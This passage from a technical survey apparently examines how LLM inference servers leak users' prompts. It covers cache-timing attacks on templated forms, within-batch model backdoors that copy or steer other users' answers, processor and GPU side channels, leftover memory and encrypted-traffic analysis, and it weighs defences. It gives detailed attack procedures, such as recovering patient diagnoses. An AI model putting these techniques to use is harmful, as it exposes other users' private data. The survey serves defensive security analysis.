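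This makes the timing difference much easier to detect, because a hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds. The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact words, so large token blocks offer no protection. The system also returns stored answers, so one user can receive text that the model wrote for another, which leaks data directly as well as through timing.

Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could detect that a user had asked about a particular person with a particular illness, such as Alice and heart disease. The victim phrased the request in different ways and mixed it with other requests. The attacker chose up to five test requests that covered the likely phrasings but were not too similar, since the cache would otherwise match them to one another. Between rounds, 1,000 unrelated requests cleared the cache.

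With one test request, the attacker detected 407 of 500 matching requests (81.4 per cent). With five, the attacker detected 477 (95.4 per cent). The false-alarm rate with five averaged 5.6 per cent, but half of the requests in that average had nothing to do with Alice or heart disease. When the victim had asked about Alice and a different illness, the attacker wrongly concluded that Alice had heart disease 15.2 per cent of the time. The attack is therefore better at showing that someone asked about Alice than at identifying her illness.

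As a remedy, Song and colleagues suggest replacing names, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders before the cache compares requests, then restoring them in the answer. This added about 6 ms to a reply that took 140 ms. They measured only the delay and did not repeat the attack to test the remedy. An attacker could presumably still learn that somebody had asked about heart disease, because the illness would stay in the text.

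### Batches shared between users

Caches can connect requests that users send hours apart, while batching groups requests that the model processes at the same time. The GPU holds the whole batch in large arrays, with a separate part for each user, and the model's calculations should not mix those parts.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, 2025) describes leaks between users whose requests are processed in the same batch. Some of these leaks require a tampered model, but others occur in unmodified models.

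For the first kind, the attacker alters the model's graph, which specifies the calculations and their order. The added steps do nothing until a prompt begins with a secret trigger phrase. They can then do one of three things:

- copy another user's answer into the attacker's answer
- replace another user's answer with the attacker's
- shift the model's internal activations to steer another user's answer, for example towards a refusal.

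The two copying attacks always work once the trigger is active, because they move data directly from one part of the batch to another. Copying the victim's answer to the attacker reveals the model's reply but not the victim's question, because the model has already processed the question by then. Replacing the victim's answer reveals neither. Steering can expose the question by making the model repeat it. In tests on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the most effective version for each model did this in at least 88 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for the unaltered models.

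A container does not prevent this, because the altered model runs inside it as the approved model. The hospital's template would stop a nurse from using this trigger, because the trigger has to come first and the template puts the guidelines before the field. A researcher who writes whole prompts could still use it, though they could not choose who shared their batch. Küchler and colleagues think the greatest risk comes from models that third parties convert or modify and then upload to public sites. An operator who downloads such a model could unknowingly install the backdoor.

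Some models mix users' data without any tampering. Küchler and colleagues report that work in 2024 by Hayes and colleagues and by Yona and colleagues showed this can happen in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. In a design called expert choice routing, each part selects a limited number of tokens from the whole batch, so one user's tokens can displace another's and change that user's answer. Küchler and colleagues describe the resulting leak of user data as real but inefficient.

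They also built a program that traces each user's data through a model's graph and checks whether it can affect anyone else's output. They ran it on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It proved that 361 kept users' data separate, found leakage between users in 269, and reached neither result for the other 1,050. The program does not support every type of calculation and cannot handle models whose array sizes depend on the data.

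The leakage came from dynamic quantization, which saves computing time by rounding numbers to one of 256 levels. To space the levels, the model finds the largest and smallest values in an array and calculates

$$\text{step} = \frac{\text{max} - \text{min}}{255}$$

In the affected files, the array included values from every user in the batch. If one user's values run from −1 to 1, the step is about 0.008. If another user's request contributes a value of 10, the step rises to about 0.043, and the model rounds the first user's values more coarsely. This can slightly change the first user's output, which would give that user a little information about the other request.

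Küchler and colleagues did not recover any text this way, and they say the leak may be difficult to exploit. Their result is much weaker evidence of danger than the cache attacks, which recovered prompts. Operators can check a model before they install it, and checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes. However, each proof covers only one set of input sizes, so operators have to check every version they plan to run.

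## Laboratory attacks when the prompt template is known

In the attacks on free text, a few unpredictable words used up most of the guesses. An attacker who knows the wording of a fixed template has fewer such words to find, because only the text that users put in the fields is unknown. In tests by Wu and colleagues, when the attacker knew the marketplace templates and wanted only the users' own text, PromptPeek recovered that text in full for 170 of the 180 prompts, compared with 56 full recoveries when the attacker knew nothing.

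Keeping the template secret is not a reliable defence. In another test by Wu and colleagues, the attacker knew the user's input and the model's answer and tried to recover the template. PromptPeek recovered in full 102 of the 180 marketplace templates and 150 of 153 templates that gave the model a role. A nurse who could also send requests directly to the server would be in much the same position as this attacker.

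### How many guesses remain

In Addagada's example of a banking assistant, knowing the template cuts the number of possible contents of a 16-token block from about 10⁸³ to 10⁸, the number of values an eight-digit account number can take. If the attacker also knows the digits that identify the bank branch, between 10⁴ and 10⁶ possibilities remain.

Even 10⁸ guesses may be too many to test in time. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) limited its attacker to 5,000 requests a minute, in line with OpenAI's limit for some customers. At that rate, testing 10⁴ guesses would take two minutes, but testing 10⁸ would take two weeks, and a busy server would probably have discarded the victim's text long before then.

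An attacker still needs only one guess to confirm that the assistant has handled a particular account, whatever the block size. The attacker could repeat the test for a list of accounts to learn which customers the assistant had recently dealt with. One guess is rarely enough when the attacker has no particular value in mind. *CacheSolidarity* simulated attacks on four public collections of prompts, and a language model's first guess recovered private details in only 1.5 to 5 per cent of cases.

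When a template has two fields, the number of guesses depends on whether the attacker can confirm one field before starting on the other. If the fields have n₁ and n₂ possible values, the most guesses the attacker needs is

$$n_1 + n_2 \ \text{(separate blocks)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad n_1 \times n_2 \ \text{(same block)}$$

Suppose a form asks for an age, with 100 possible values, and then for one of 5,000 diagnoses. If a block ends after the age and before the diagnosis, the attacker can confirm the age from a match on that block and then try diagnoses, which takes at most 5,100 guesses in total. If both fields are in the same block, the block matches only when both guesses are right, and the attacker may need 500,000 guesses. With 16-token blocks, 15 tokens of fixed wording between the fields guarantee that a block ends between them.

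A block can also end in the middle of a field. If each digit of the eight-digit account number is one token and the block ends after the fourth, the attacker can find the first four digits in at most 10,000 guesses and the last four in at most 10,000 more, for a total of 20,000 instead of 100 million. On a server that matches single tokens, as SGLang can, the attacker could find the digits one by one in at most 80 guesses.

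Wu and colleagues give the example of a marketplace template that asked for the user's gender, age, weight and height. PromptPeek recovered all four in 60 requests, not counting the dummy requests that the attack also needs.

### How large the signal is

Because repeating a guess is unreliable, the attacker has to read the result from a single measurement. How clear that measurement is depends largely on where the field is in the prompt template.

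Zheng and colleagues model the prefill time T of a prompt with n tokens, of which k are already in the cache, as

$$T \propto n\,(n-k)$$

For a prompt of a given length, the time saved is proportional to the number of matching tokens. Addagada measured a saving of 0.055 ms per token with 2,119 shared tokens. At that rate, one matching block saves 0.9 ms and 2,000 matching tokens save 110 ms.

Addagada also measured a shorter shared text of 1,447 tokens, where the delay fell from 104.1 to 38.7 ms, a saving of 0.045 ms per token. At that rate, the saving would be 0.7 ms for a block and 90 ms for 2,000 tokens. The formula predicts a smaller saving per token in a shorter prompt, so the two measurements are roughly consistent. The figures for one block and for 2,000 tokens assume linear scaling, as Addagada did not time either case.

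A field followed by a long fixed text is much easier to confirm than a field at the end, where the attacker has to detect a difference of about 1 ms that network delays could easily hide. *CacheSolidarity* found cache hits and misses hard to tell apart even for whole prompts of up to about 100 tokens. Song and colleagues estimated 0.45 ms per token for a model with 70 billion parameters, so one block would save about 7 ms at that rate.

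When a template begins with a long shared text, that text accounts for most of the cache that users share. Everyone's prompt matches it, so the match reveals nothing about what anyone typed. Addagada acknowledges this, but elsewhere in the paper describes this layout as the most exposed, which seems to contradict it. A match can reveal something if the shared text is itself secret, for example because it contains a company's internal policies.

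When the field is at the top, an attacker's wrong guesses fill the cache quickly. If the hospital put the diagnosis before its guidelines, the server would need 128 new blocks for every wrong diagnosis. In a cache the size of Zheng and colleagues', which held 250,000 tokens, a nurse could try about 120 diagnoses before the wrong guesses pushed out the text the nurse was looking for. With the diagnosis near the end, as in the hospital's actual template, a wrong guess needs only three new blocks, so the cache would have room for about 5,200 guesses. A researcher who writes whole prompts could save space by shortening the text after the field, but this would weaken the signal.

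### Recovering the fields of a medical form

Zheng and colleagues tested how much an attacker could recover from a template much like the hospital's. Their form for medical advice had six fields: age, gender, past diseases, symptoms, how long the symptoms had lasted, and the type of advice wanted. Users could choose diseases and symptoms from a menu or type their own. The researchers estimated that the form allowed more than 2 × 10⁴² combinations.

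The attacker was an ordinary user who knew the template and could time replies. Before the attack, they sent several hundred requests to learn how the delay varied with the number of matching blocks. They also studied about 16,000 records the researchers had extracted from real conversations between patients and doctors, to learn which answers were common and which tended to occur together. They then attacked the fields in order. Age and gender have few possible values, so the attacker tried every one and used the results to decide which diseases to try first.

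The server ran vLLM and a 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. After timing 600 requests in advance, the attacker counted the matching blocks correctly 86 to 87 per cent of the time and was right about whether a whole field matched at least 97 per cent of the time. Fields were easier to judge because miscounting by one block seldom changed the answer. The fields must start at least 16 tokens apart for the total number of guesses to be the sum of the guesses for each field. The form filled any unused space in the disease and symptom fields with standard text, which probably helped the attacker by giving each right guess more tokens to match.

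The researchers compared four ways of choosing guesses. Most of the results below come from a realistic setting in which the attacker had five minutes, 5,000 requests a minute and a cache of 250,000 tokens. The last column gives the results without these limits.

| How the attacker chose guesses | Diseases | Symptoms | All fields | All fields, no limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from values in the records | 45.5% | 9% | 8% | 22% |
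| Simple statistical model (naive Bayes) | 54% | 13.5% | 12.5% | 26.5% |
| Word-by-word probabilities | 62% | 12.5% | 9.5% | 49% |
| Language model trained on the records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The attack's often-quoted success rates, 62 per cent for diseases and 13.5 per cent for symptoms, come from different methods. The naive Bayes model was the best at recovering a complete form, succeeding for one user in eight after an average of 1,086 attempts. The 62 per cent figure may be slightly too high, because the reported average time for that method was 348 seconds, longer than the 300-second limit.

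Random guesses from the attacker's records found the diseases almost half the time, so an attacker who knew the template and had a list of likely values did not need a sophisticated method. Symptoms were harder to identify because users could list up to five and the attacker had to match them all exactly. Much of the test data came from the same collection as the attacker's records, so an attacker with less suitable records would probably do worse.

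Addagada reports a 100 per cent success rate for InputSnatch against an unprotected server, but in a simulation where a correct guess always produces a cache hit. Zheng and colleagues' own results better indicate what an attacker could achieve.

They also acknowledge that the attack can't link a recovered form to a particular person, but that depends on the template. Wu and colleagues give the example of a financial assistant whose template contains the customer's name and account number. If the hospital's template had a patient number followed by a diagnosis, someone who knew the number could find that patient's diagnosis in at most 5,000 guesses.

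Zheng and colleagues separately attacked a semantic cache. This attack does not require a known template, only a prompt with a similar meaning. They tried to find questions that other users had asked a legal advice service, and found a close enough match for between 43 and 100 per cent of the test questions, depending on the area of law.

### A private field in front of a shared document

Many services look up documents relevant to a question and insert them into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An ordinary prefix cache can't reuse a document if the text before it differs. LMCache, a caching program that works with vLLM, can reuse stored passages anywhere in a prompt, recomputing only the parts that depend on the new surroundings. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe SpliceLeak, an attack on such systems, in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix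 KV Cache in RAG*.

In the test closest to a fixed template, the prompt contained the words "Patient medical profile:", then a disease, then a shared document of about 2,000 tokens. The attacker knew everything except the disease and tried five common ones. Wrong guesses took 1,155 ms on average, and the right one, HIV, took 98 ms. The attack used about 21 requests. Sun and colleagues repeated it on 30 templates with documents of varying length, and found the right answer every time with both of the 7-billion-parameter models they tested. The median time difference was 358 ms for one model and 446 ms for the other.

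These results confirm how much a field's position matters. The difference of 1,057 ms is about ten times what Addagada's figures suggest for a text of that length, although the hardware and software were different. The results are weaker evidence of the danger of reusing passages anywhere in a prompt. Sun and colleagues attribute the slow replies to failed prefix matches that made the server recompute the whole prompt. This would also happen with an ordinary prefix cache. The test was also easy in one respect, because the right answer was always among a handful of candidates.

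In another test, the attacker tried to recover free text placed before the document, working backwards one word at a time. The victim had written that test results confirmed an aggressive, advanced-stage pancreatic cancer. With 20 candidates for each word, the attacker recovered the last five words. The right word took about 42 ms and wrong ones about 180 ms. According to Sun and colleagues, the right word reduces recomputation where the private text meets the document.

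They then ran this attack on 65 more prompts, recovering ten tokens from each, and again succeeded every time. But they always included the right token among the 21 candidates, so the result shows that the timing signal was clear, not that an attacker could guess the words. The attacker also has to know the exact length of the private text. Sun and colleagues could infer the length from the delay, but only to within about 30 tokens.

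Every version of SpliceLeak requires the attacker and victim to share a server that reuses passages in this way. The attacker must also know which document the victim's prompt contained, and must act while that document is still in the cache.

### What a template prevents, and how to lay one out

A template makes private text easier to guess, but it also limits what users can do. Wu and colleagues say an attack like theirs requires that the cache keeps text for a long time, that users can detect when the server reuses it, and that users have extensive control over their requests. Someone who can only fill in a form, such as a nurse, loses most of that control. They can't extend a guess one token at a time, cut the answer to a single token to save time, or write prompts designed to clear the cache. If the field has a maximum length, there is less private text to recover, and if the answer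 has a predictable length and form, its size and timing reveal less. None of this restricts a researcher who can send their own prompts to the same server.

The template's layout can reduce the risk further, most simply by putting private fields last so that little or no text after them can match. In the hospital's case, the 2,000 tokens of guidelines and 40 tokens of instructions would come first and fill 127 blocks, with eight tokens left over. A three-token diagnosis would then end 11 tokens into block 128. vLLM would not store this block until the model had filled it with the first five tokens of its answer. Even then, a nurse who entered the same diagnosis would see no difference in timing, because their own prompt would also end partway through the block and so could not match it.

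This protection has limits. A diagnosis of eight tokens or more would fill the block and produce a small signal. A researcher could also fill the block by copying the whole prompt and adding the first five tokens of the expected answer, which is easy if every answer begins with the same words. On a server that sorts requests by the length of their match, one extra token is enough to change the order. Wu and colleagues recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height from a template that had those fields at the end.

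A stronger measure is to stop sharing cached blocks at the first one that contains private text. Users would still share the blocks for the guidelines, but not those for the diagnosis or anything after it. Addagada proposes doing this with a secret value for each user. However, vLLM's cache salt currently applies to the whole prompt, so operators would have to modify the server.

An operator who can't modify the server can get much the same effect by having the form's software insert new random text just before the first private field in each request. An attacker would then have to guess that text before testing the field. Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who didn't know the preceding text, using an ordinary prefix cache and a 300-token document. The timing difference between right and wrong guesses fell from 17.68 ms to 0.06 ms, too small to distinguish from noise.

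The random text has to be long enough to fill at least one whole block, which the attacker would have to guess all at once. With 16-token blocks, 31 random tokens are always enough. If each token were a random digit, the block would have 10¹⁶ possibilities. On a server that matches single tokens, however, the attacker could find the digits one at a time, in at most 310 guesses. Random words from the model's whole vocabulary would be much safer there, since each could take tens of thousands of guesses and a language model could not predict them. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest adding rare tokens to prompts as a defence against PromptPeek.

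Random text may not help on servers that use LMCache to reuse passages anywhere in a prompt, because this feature is designed to match a passage even when the text before it is different. The operator would have to turn the feature off for private text or store each user's passages separately.

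## Laboratory attacks through shared processors and memory

The hospital's scan software never sends the model a request, so it cannot test guesses against the prefix cache. The template's layout and any random text in front of the field therefore have little effect on what the software can detect. It runs in its own container but shares the processor, main memory and GPU with the model, and it can time its own work on all three.

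### How contention becomes a signal

In Prime+Probe, an attack on processor caches, the attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, lets the victim run, then reads the data again. A slow read means the victim's data has pushed the attacker's out. This reveals which part of the cache the victim used, but not the exact memory address, because many addresses share each part.

Flush+Reload is more precise, but it works only if the attacker and victim share physical memory, for example because both have opened the same file. The attacker removes a piece of the shared data from the cache, waits, and reads it again. A fast read means the victim used that piece during the wait.

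Address translation can leak information in a similar way. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the hardware converts into physical ones. A translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores recent conversions. When the victim's conversions displace the attacker's, the attacker's next access takes longer because the hardware has to look up the address again.

Memory bandwidth gives a cruder signal. Requests to main memory wait in a queue at a memory controller, so the attacker's reads slow down when the victim moves a lot of data. The slowdown shows how busy the victim is, but to recover text, an attacker usually needs something more specific, such as a memory address that depends on the words.

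### Reading tokens from a processor cache

Before a language model processes a token, it fetches the token's embedding, the row of numbers that represents it, from a table with one row per vocabulary token. In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used Flush+Reload to see which rows a model had fetched. Most software for running models on personal computers does this lookup on the CPU, even when a GPU does the rest of the work. The model also feeds each token of its answer back in as input, so the lookups expose the answer as well as the prompt.

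The layout of model files is public, so the attacker can calculate where each row is. If the table starts at address a and each row holds D numbers of b bytes, then

$$\text{address of row } i = a + i \times D \times b$$

With 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, a row would fill 8,192 bytes. Caches typically handle data in pieces of 64 bytes, so it is easy to tell one row from the next. The attack then has five steps:

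1. A spy program opens the model file in read-only mode and maps it into its own memory. The victim's software has mapped the same file, so the operating system gives both programs the same physical copy.
2. The spy flushes and reloads one address in every row, over and over, and records which reads are fast and when.
3. A dense burst of fast reads marks prefill, when the model looks up the whole prompt. Regularly spaced ones mark decode.
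4. A language model trained for the purpose cleans up the list of answer tokens. An interval twice the usual length suggests that the spy missed a token, while a hit between two regular ones is probably noise.
5. A second trained model puts the prompt's tokens in order, using the reconstructed answer as a guide. It has to do this because the server looks up the prompt's tokens in parallel, which scrambles their order.

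Gao and colleagues trained both models on artificial data, so the spy never had to send the victim's model a request. The biggest obstacle was a feature of recent Intel processors that predicts which data a program will need. It followed the spy's list of addresses and loaded the data at almost all of them into the cache, producing 5.6 million false hits a second. The researchers avoided this by storing each address as a distance from a base address, which the processor did not treat as an address.

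The attack was tested on a desktop computer with an Intel 13900K processor and an NVIDIA RTX 3060 GPU, running llama.cpp with five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters. Compared character by character, the reconstructed answers were on average 94.8 per cent similar to the originals, and the reconstructed prompts 82.7 per cent. Cosine similarity, a measure of similarity in meaning, averaged 98.7 per cent for answers and 98.0 per cent for prompts.

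The scores for similarity in meaning overstate how precisely the attack recovered prompts. In one test, the researchers had their model guess the prompt from the answer alone, without the prompt's cache data. Similarity in meaning fell only from 96.9 to 91.5 per cent, while character similarity fell from 76.2 to 55.2 per cent. Long prompts were also hard to put back in order, and character similarity was only 32 to 34 per cent for those of about 180 to 210 tokens.

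However, the hospital's long template would offer little protection. The spy would know all of it except the diagnosis, which the model's answer would probably name in tokens that the spy sees in order.

Gao and colleagues tested the attack only between ordinary processes. Separate containers would probably stop it in that form, because the vendor's container has its own file system and cannot open the hospital's model file. An operator could undo this protection by mounting one copy of a model in both containers to save disk space.

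Page deduplication could also let the vendor share memory with the hospital without opening the hospital's model file. With this feature, the operating system finds identical pages of memory in different programs and keeps only one copy. If the hospital used a public model, the vendor could load the same model and might then share the hospital's copy in memory. Operators can avoid this by turning deduplication off. They can also make the server load a private copy of the model instead of mapping the file. In llama.cpp, this made loading 17 per cent slower and used about 32 per cent more memory when two or more copies of the server were running.

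The attack also depends on where the server looks up tokens. It worked on nine of ten programs tested with a GPU, including Ollama and LM Studio, both popular for running models at home. It failed on the tenth, Hugging Face's Transformers, which did the lookup on the GPU. The ten programs did not include vLLM or SGLang.

*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on detokenization, the step in which the CPU turns each token number in the answer back into text. The attack does not need a shared model file. The CPU looks up each token number in a table that stays in the same place in memory for as long as the server runs. The attacker uses Flush+Reload on the detokenization library's code to detect when a lookup is happening, then uses Prime+Probe on the processor core's smallest cache. Many tokens leave similar traces, so the attack sorts them into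 groups and uses a language model to choose the token in each group that fits the context.

Weiss and colleagues report that this attack recovered the meaning of answers on laptops and desktops, and from OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. The attack does not recover prompts directly.

The vendor's container would face three obstacles. The spy has to share the library's code in memory with the server, but containers built separately normally have their own copies. It has to send the model prompts beforehand to learn the traces, but the vendor has no access to the hospital's server. It also has to run on the same processor core as the server at the same time, which is possible only with hyper-threading. An operator can turn hyper-threading off, but Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25 to 35 per cent for doing so.

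### Programs that share one GPU

The hospital's two containers could share its one GPU by taking turns (time-slicing) or by each using a Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partition. A GPU can have up to seven partitions, each with its own computing units, cache and memory. NVIDIA also offers Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets several programs run on the GPU at once.

Time-slicing lets one program measure how long another program's turns on the GPU last. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues ran an empty loop that took slightly longer than one turn, so the GPU had to interrupt it and let the victim run before it could finish. The extra delay was the length of the victim's turn. From a series of these delays, they identified which of 20 image-recognition models a victim was training, with an average F1 score (which accounts for both missed and false identifications) of 94.4 per cent.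 They also identified, with about 93 per cent accuracy, which of 200 websites a victim had opened in Chrome.

MPS did not prevent the attack on websites. Other programs running on the GPU made the attack on models less accurate, and its score fell to 50 per cent in the worst case, when the number of programs kept changing. The researchers did not try to recover text from a language model.

*Veiled Pathways* describes further leaks under MPS, from changes in the GPU's memory clock speed and from the use of the GPU's video and image hardware. It also describes a channel that bypasses MIG.

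MIG should be much safer, because neighbours no longer compete for the same cache. But researchers keep finding parts of the chip that the partitions still share. An early example was the TLB on NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, which *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) exploited. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker could use it to identify an image-recognition model, but only while the victim was loading the model. The attack did not reveal prompts. NVIDIA says it has closed this channel on the next generation, Hopper, which includes the H100.

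Gu and colleagues found another channel on Hopper. It involves memory barriers, instructions that make a program's earlier reads and writes finish before later ones begin. The GPU issues them whenever a program launches a kernel, a function that runs on the GPU. A barrier in one partition slightly delays reads in the others. The attacker repeats a type of read whose timing is unusually stable and watches for it to take about 0.7 per cent longer.

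A single run of a small language model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, launched about 19,000 kernels. The timing pattern of these launches differs between models, and the attack used it to identify which of 20 language models was running, with an F1 score of 94.3 per cent. Prefill launches fewer, longer kernels than decode, so the attacker can also tell the two phases apart and time them. From these timings, the attack inferred the exact length of GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens 97.4 per cent of the time. It did not recover any text.

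These results assume that the server handles one request at a time. If it processes several in a batch, the attacker can see the lengths of the answers but not reliably match them to requests. The attacks on language models also did not work on the older A100 and A30, where launching a kernel does not trigger barriers. Gu and colleagues suggest that the victim could defend itself by issuing random barriers from a second partition or by combining its kernels into fewer, longer ones. Combining kernels takes a lot of engineering, especially for programs that rely on NVIDIA's closed software.

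*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) attacks MIG on the GH200, a chip that combines a CPU with a Hopper GPU. When the GPU has read a region of main memory 256 times, the hardware alerts the driver, which moves the data into the GPU's own memory. All MIG partitions share the hardware counters and the driver. The spy triggers moves of its own data and counts how many more reads it can make before each move. The count is normally 20 to 30, but it rises when another tenant is keeping the driver busy, because the move takes longer.

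In this attack, each tenant has a separate partition inside a separate container, the strongest isolation available to tenants on the GH200. The attack identified which of 20 language models was running, with an F1 score of up to 93.7 per cent. Accuracy fell to 72 per cent when the researchers trained their classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's.

The attack also estimated the total number of tokens in a prompt and its answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but this result comes from 20 prompts to one model with a billion parameters. The estimate relied on detecting when the model's program started and shut down, and the test across cloud providers relied on the burst of activity as a model loaded. The hospital's server runs all day, so individual requests would not produce either signal.

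NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider PAGE404 a security issue because the leak was coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The researchers reply that their attack does not require tenants to share NVLink. However, the leak was coarse, as NVIDIA said, because they recovered no prompt text.

### Two GPUs on one memory controller

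Giving each tenant a whole GPU, as Senges did for each project, removes these channels between partitions. But the GPUs may still share main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used this sharing to detect a language model running on a neighbouring GPU.

When a GPU writes to main memory, a unit called the IOMMU checks and translates the addresses. If the victim writes to many different pages, the IOMMU repeatedly fetches translations from main memory, and these fetches compete with other reads. The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads its own buffer and times each read.

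At a constant 4 GB per second, a victim that wrote to many pages slowed the attacker's reads by 80 nanoseconds, while one that reused a few pages had almost no effect. The difference disappeared when the researchers switched the IOMMU off and returned when they switched it back on. In a controlled test, an attacker in a Docker container could distinguish perfectly between an artificial workload writing to memory and the same workload sitting idle.

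A real language model was harder to observe. The researchers used models that were partly stored in main memory because GPU space was limited. For each half-second, the attack predicted whether the model was generating text, with an AUC of 0.888, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

On a more sensitive machine, the attack could also rank answers by length. The correlation between estimated and true rank was about 0.99 when the researchers fixed the length of each answer in advance, and 0.71 to 0.80 when the model could stop on its own within a 256-token limit. These figures cover only runs in which the attack separated one request from the next, which it did in six of nine attempts on the larger models.

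The attack could sometimes detect that a model had refused to answer, because refusals tend to be short. Balanced accuracy (50 per cent is chance) reached 95.5 per cent on one small model. On a larger model from the same family, it was 65 and 82 per cent in two attempts, and a third attempt failed. The attack did not work on Mistral-7B, because that model answered almost all the forbidden questions at full length. The attack never recovered the text of a prompt or an answer.

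The hospital's server would probably be a poor target for this attack. Song, Cao and colleagues also tested it on vLLM with LMCache storing keys and values in main memory, and detection was no better than chance in all four configurations they tried. One likely reason is that this software writes to main memory in short bursts. Even against more suitable targets, the attack could not separate requests that were a second or less apart. It also needed other activity to keep the memory busy, which an attacker can generate.

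An operator can also prevent the attack by placing tenants on different memory controllers. On a server with two processors, a victim on the attacker's controller slowed reads by 336 nanoseconds, while a victim on the other controller slowed them by 0.3 nanoseconds.

### Text left in memory

Besides observing contention while a victim's program runs, an attacker can recover text from data the program leaves in memory after it finishes. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small, fast memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. The researchers used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's answers. Apple fixed it in its newer chips, Qualcomm and Imagination released updates, and AMD announced an optional protective mode. The researchers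 did not find the flaw in NVIDIA's GPUs.

Main memory can also retain prompts after the server has answered them. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) put a unique marker in each prompt they sent to a llama.cpp server, then searched the server's memory for the markers. After a single answer, they found 13 or 14 copies of the prompt. After 12 users had taken turns on the server, its memory still held text from 11 of them, in 110 copies.

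The server makes new copies of the prompt as it unpacks the request, inserts the prompt into a template and converts it into tokens. When it no longer needs a copy, it marks that memory as free but does not overwrite it. Copies remained even when a GPU did part of the work, because the CPU still prepares each prompt.

Ibrahim and colleagues modified the server to wipe some of these copies. The number of copies fell from 110 to 78 and the amount of recoverable text from 10.8 to 3.4 MB, but they could still recover text from 11 of the 12 users. Wiping the KV cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6 per cent, so the main difficulty is finding every copy rather than erasing them without slowing the server. After the server shut down, they found no markers in the memory they examined, but they did not check whether the machine had overwritten the physical memory.

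The attacking program in this experiment ran under the same user account as the server, but a container prevents the vendor's program from seeing the server's processes or reading their memory. Someone who breaks into the hospital's container, escapes from another one or administers the host could read earlier users' prompts left in memory, as well as those the server is handling at the time. Restarting the server regularly would limit how far back they could read.

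The same study found leftover user data outside the server's working memory. By default, the version of LM Studio it tested wrote prompts to a log file, where they remained readable days later. llama.cpp has an option to save and restore conversations, and with it on, any user with a valid key could restore another user's conversation. This worked in all 200 trials, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the other user's secret in its answer. A container cannot prevent this direct leak between users of one server, but the operator can avoid it by leaving the option off.

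### Landing on the victim's machine

In these experiments, the researchers put the spy and the victim on the same machine. The hospital has done the same by hosting the vendor's software. An attacker in a public cloud would first have to get a program onto the victim's machine. Song, Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which cloud customers did this, confirmed the placement through a side channel and extracted encryption keys from another virtual machine. That research shows co-location is possible, but not how much it would cost to find a particular inference server today.

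Sharing a host is not enough for most of the attacks, as the table shows.

| Attack | What the spy must share with the victim | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | CPU and the same copy of the model in memory | Text of prompts and answers |
| Weiss and colleagues | Processor core and library code | Text of answers |
| Kim and colleagues | GPU, through time-slicing or MPS | Image model in training, or website visited |
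| Gu and colleagues | H100 or H200 divided by MIG | Language model and length of answer |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200 divided by MIG | Language model and total length |
| Song, Cao and colleagues | Memory controller | Times of activity, length of answer and some refusals |

An operator controls most of the items in the middle column. They can pin containers to different processor cores, keep separate copies of the model, and reserve a GPU or a whole machine for confidential work.

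Both attacks that recovered text relied on observing a table lookup whose address depended on the token. The GPU attacks measured how often and for how long the victim used the hardware. A typical model does nearly the same calculations whichever word it is processing, so more precise timing would improve the estimate of an answer's length without revealing its words. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because they send different tokens to different parts of the network. Weiss and colleagues mention an earlier cache attack that used this routing to infer text.

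When a fixed prompt has few possible answers, an attacker may be able to identify the answer from its length alone. Suppose the hospital's form returned either a one-line note that a patient needed no treatment or a full page of instructions. An attacker who could time the answer would know which one the nurse had received.

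## What encrypted network traffic reveals

A container cannot protect an answer after it leaves the container. When the server sends the answer to the nurse, an eavesdropper on the ward's Wi-Fi can record the size and timing of the encrypted packets. The eavesdropper doesn't need to share the server's hardware or send it guesses while the nurse's text is still in the cache, as cache-timing attackers do.

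### How words become packet sizes

Web services usually encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain that TLS preserves the length of a message apart from a constant C:

$$\text{size after encryption} = \text{size before encryption} + C$$

When a server streams an answer, each packet carries only the latest token or small group of tokens, so its size depends on the length of those tokens. The gap before each packet depends on how long the model took to compute its tokens. If the server sent the answer in one piece, an observer would learn only its total length and how long the model took.

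*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) shows how to infer the number of tokens in a packet from its size when using DeepSeek's API, which adds about 264 bytes of fixed formatting per token. An 804-byte packet must contain three tokens, because their formatting takes up 792 bytes and leaves 12 for text. DeepSeek's own chatbot sends each token separately, so an observer can work out each token's exact length.

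### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

In 2024, many services sent one token per packet. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn et al., 2024) found that 11 of the 16 AI services examined, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, revealed token lengths.

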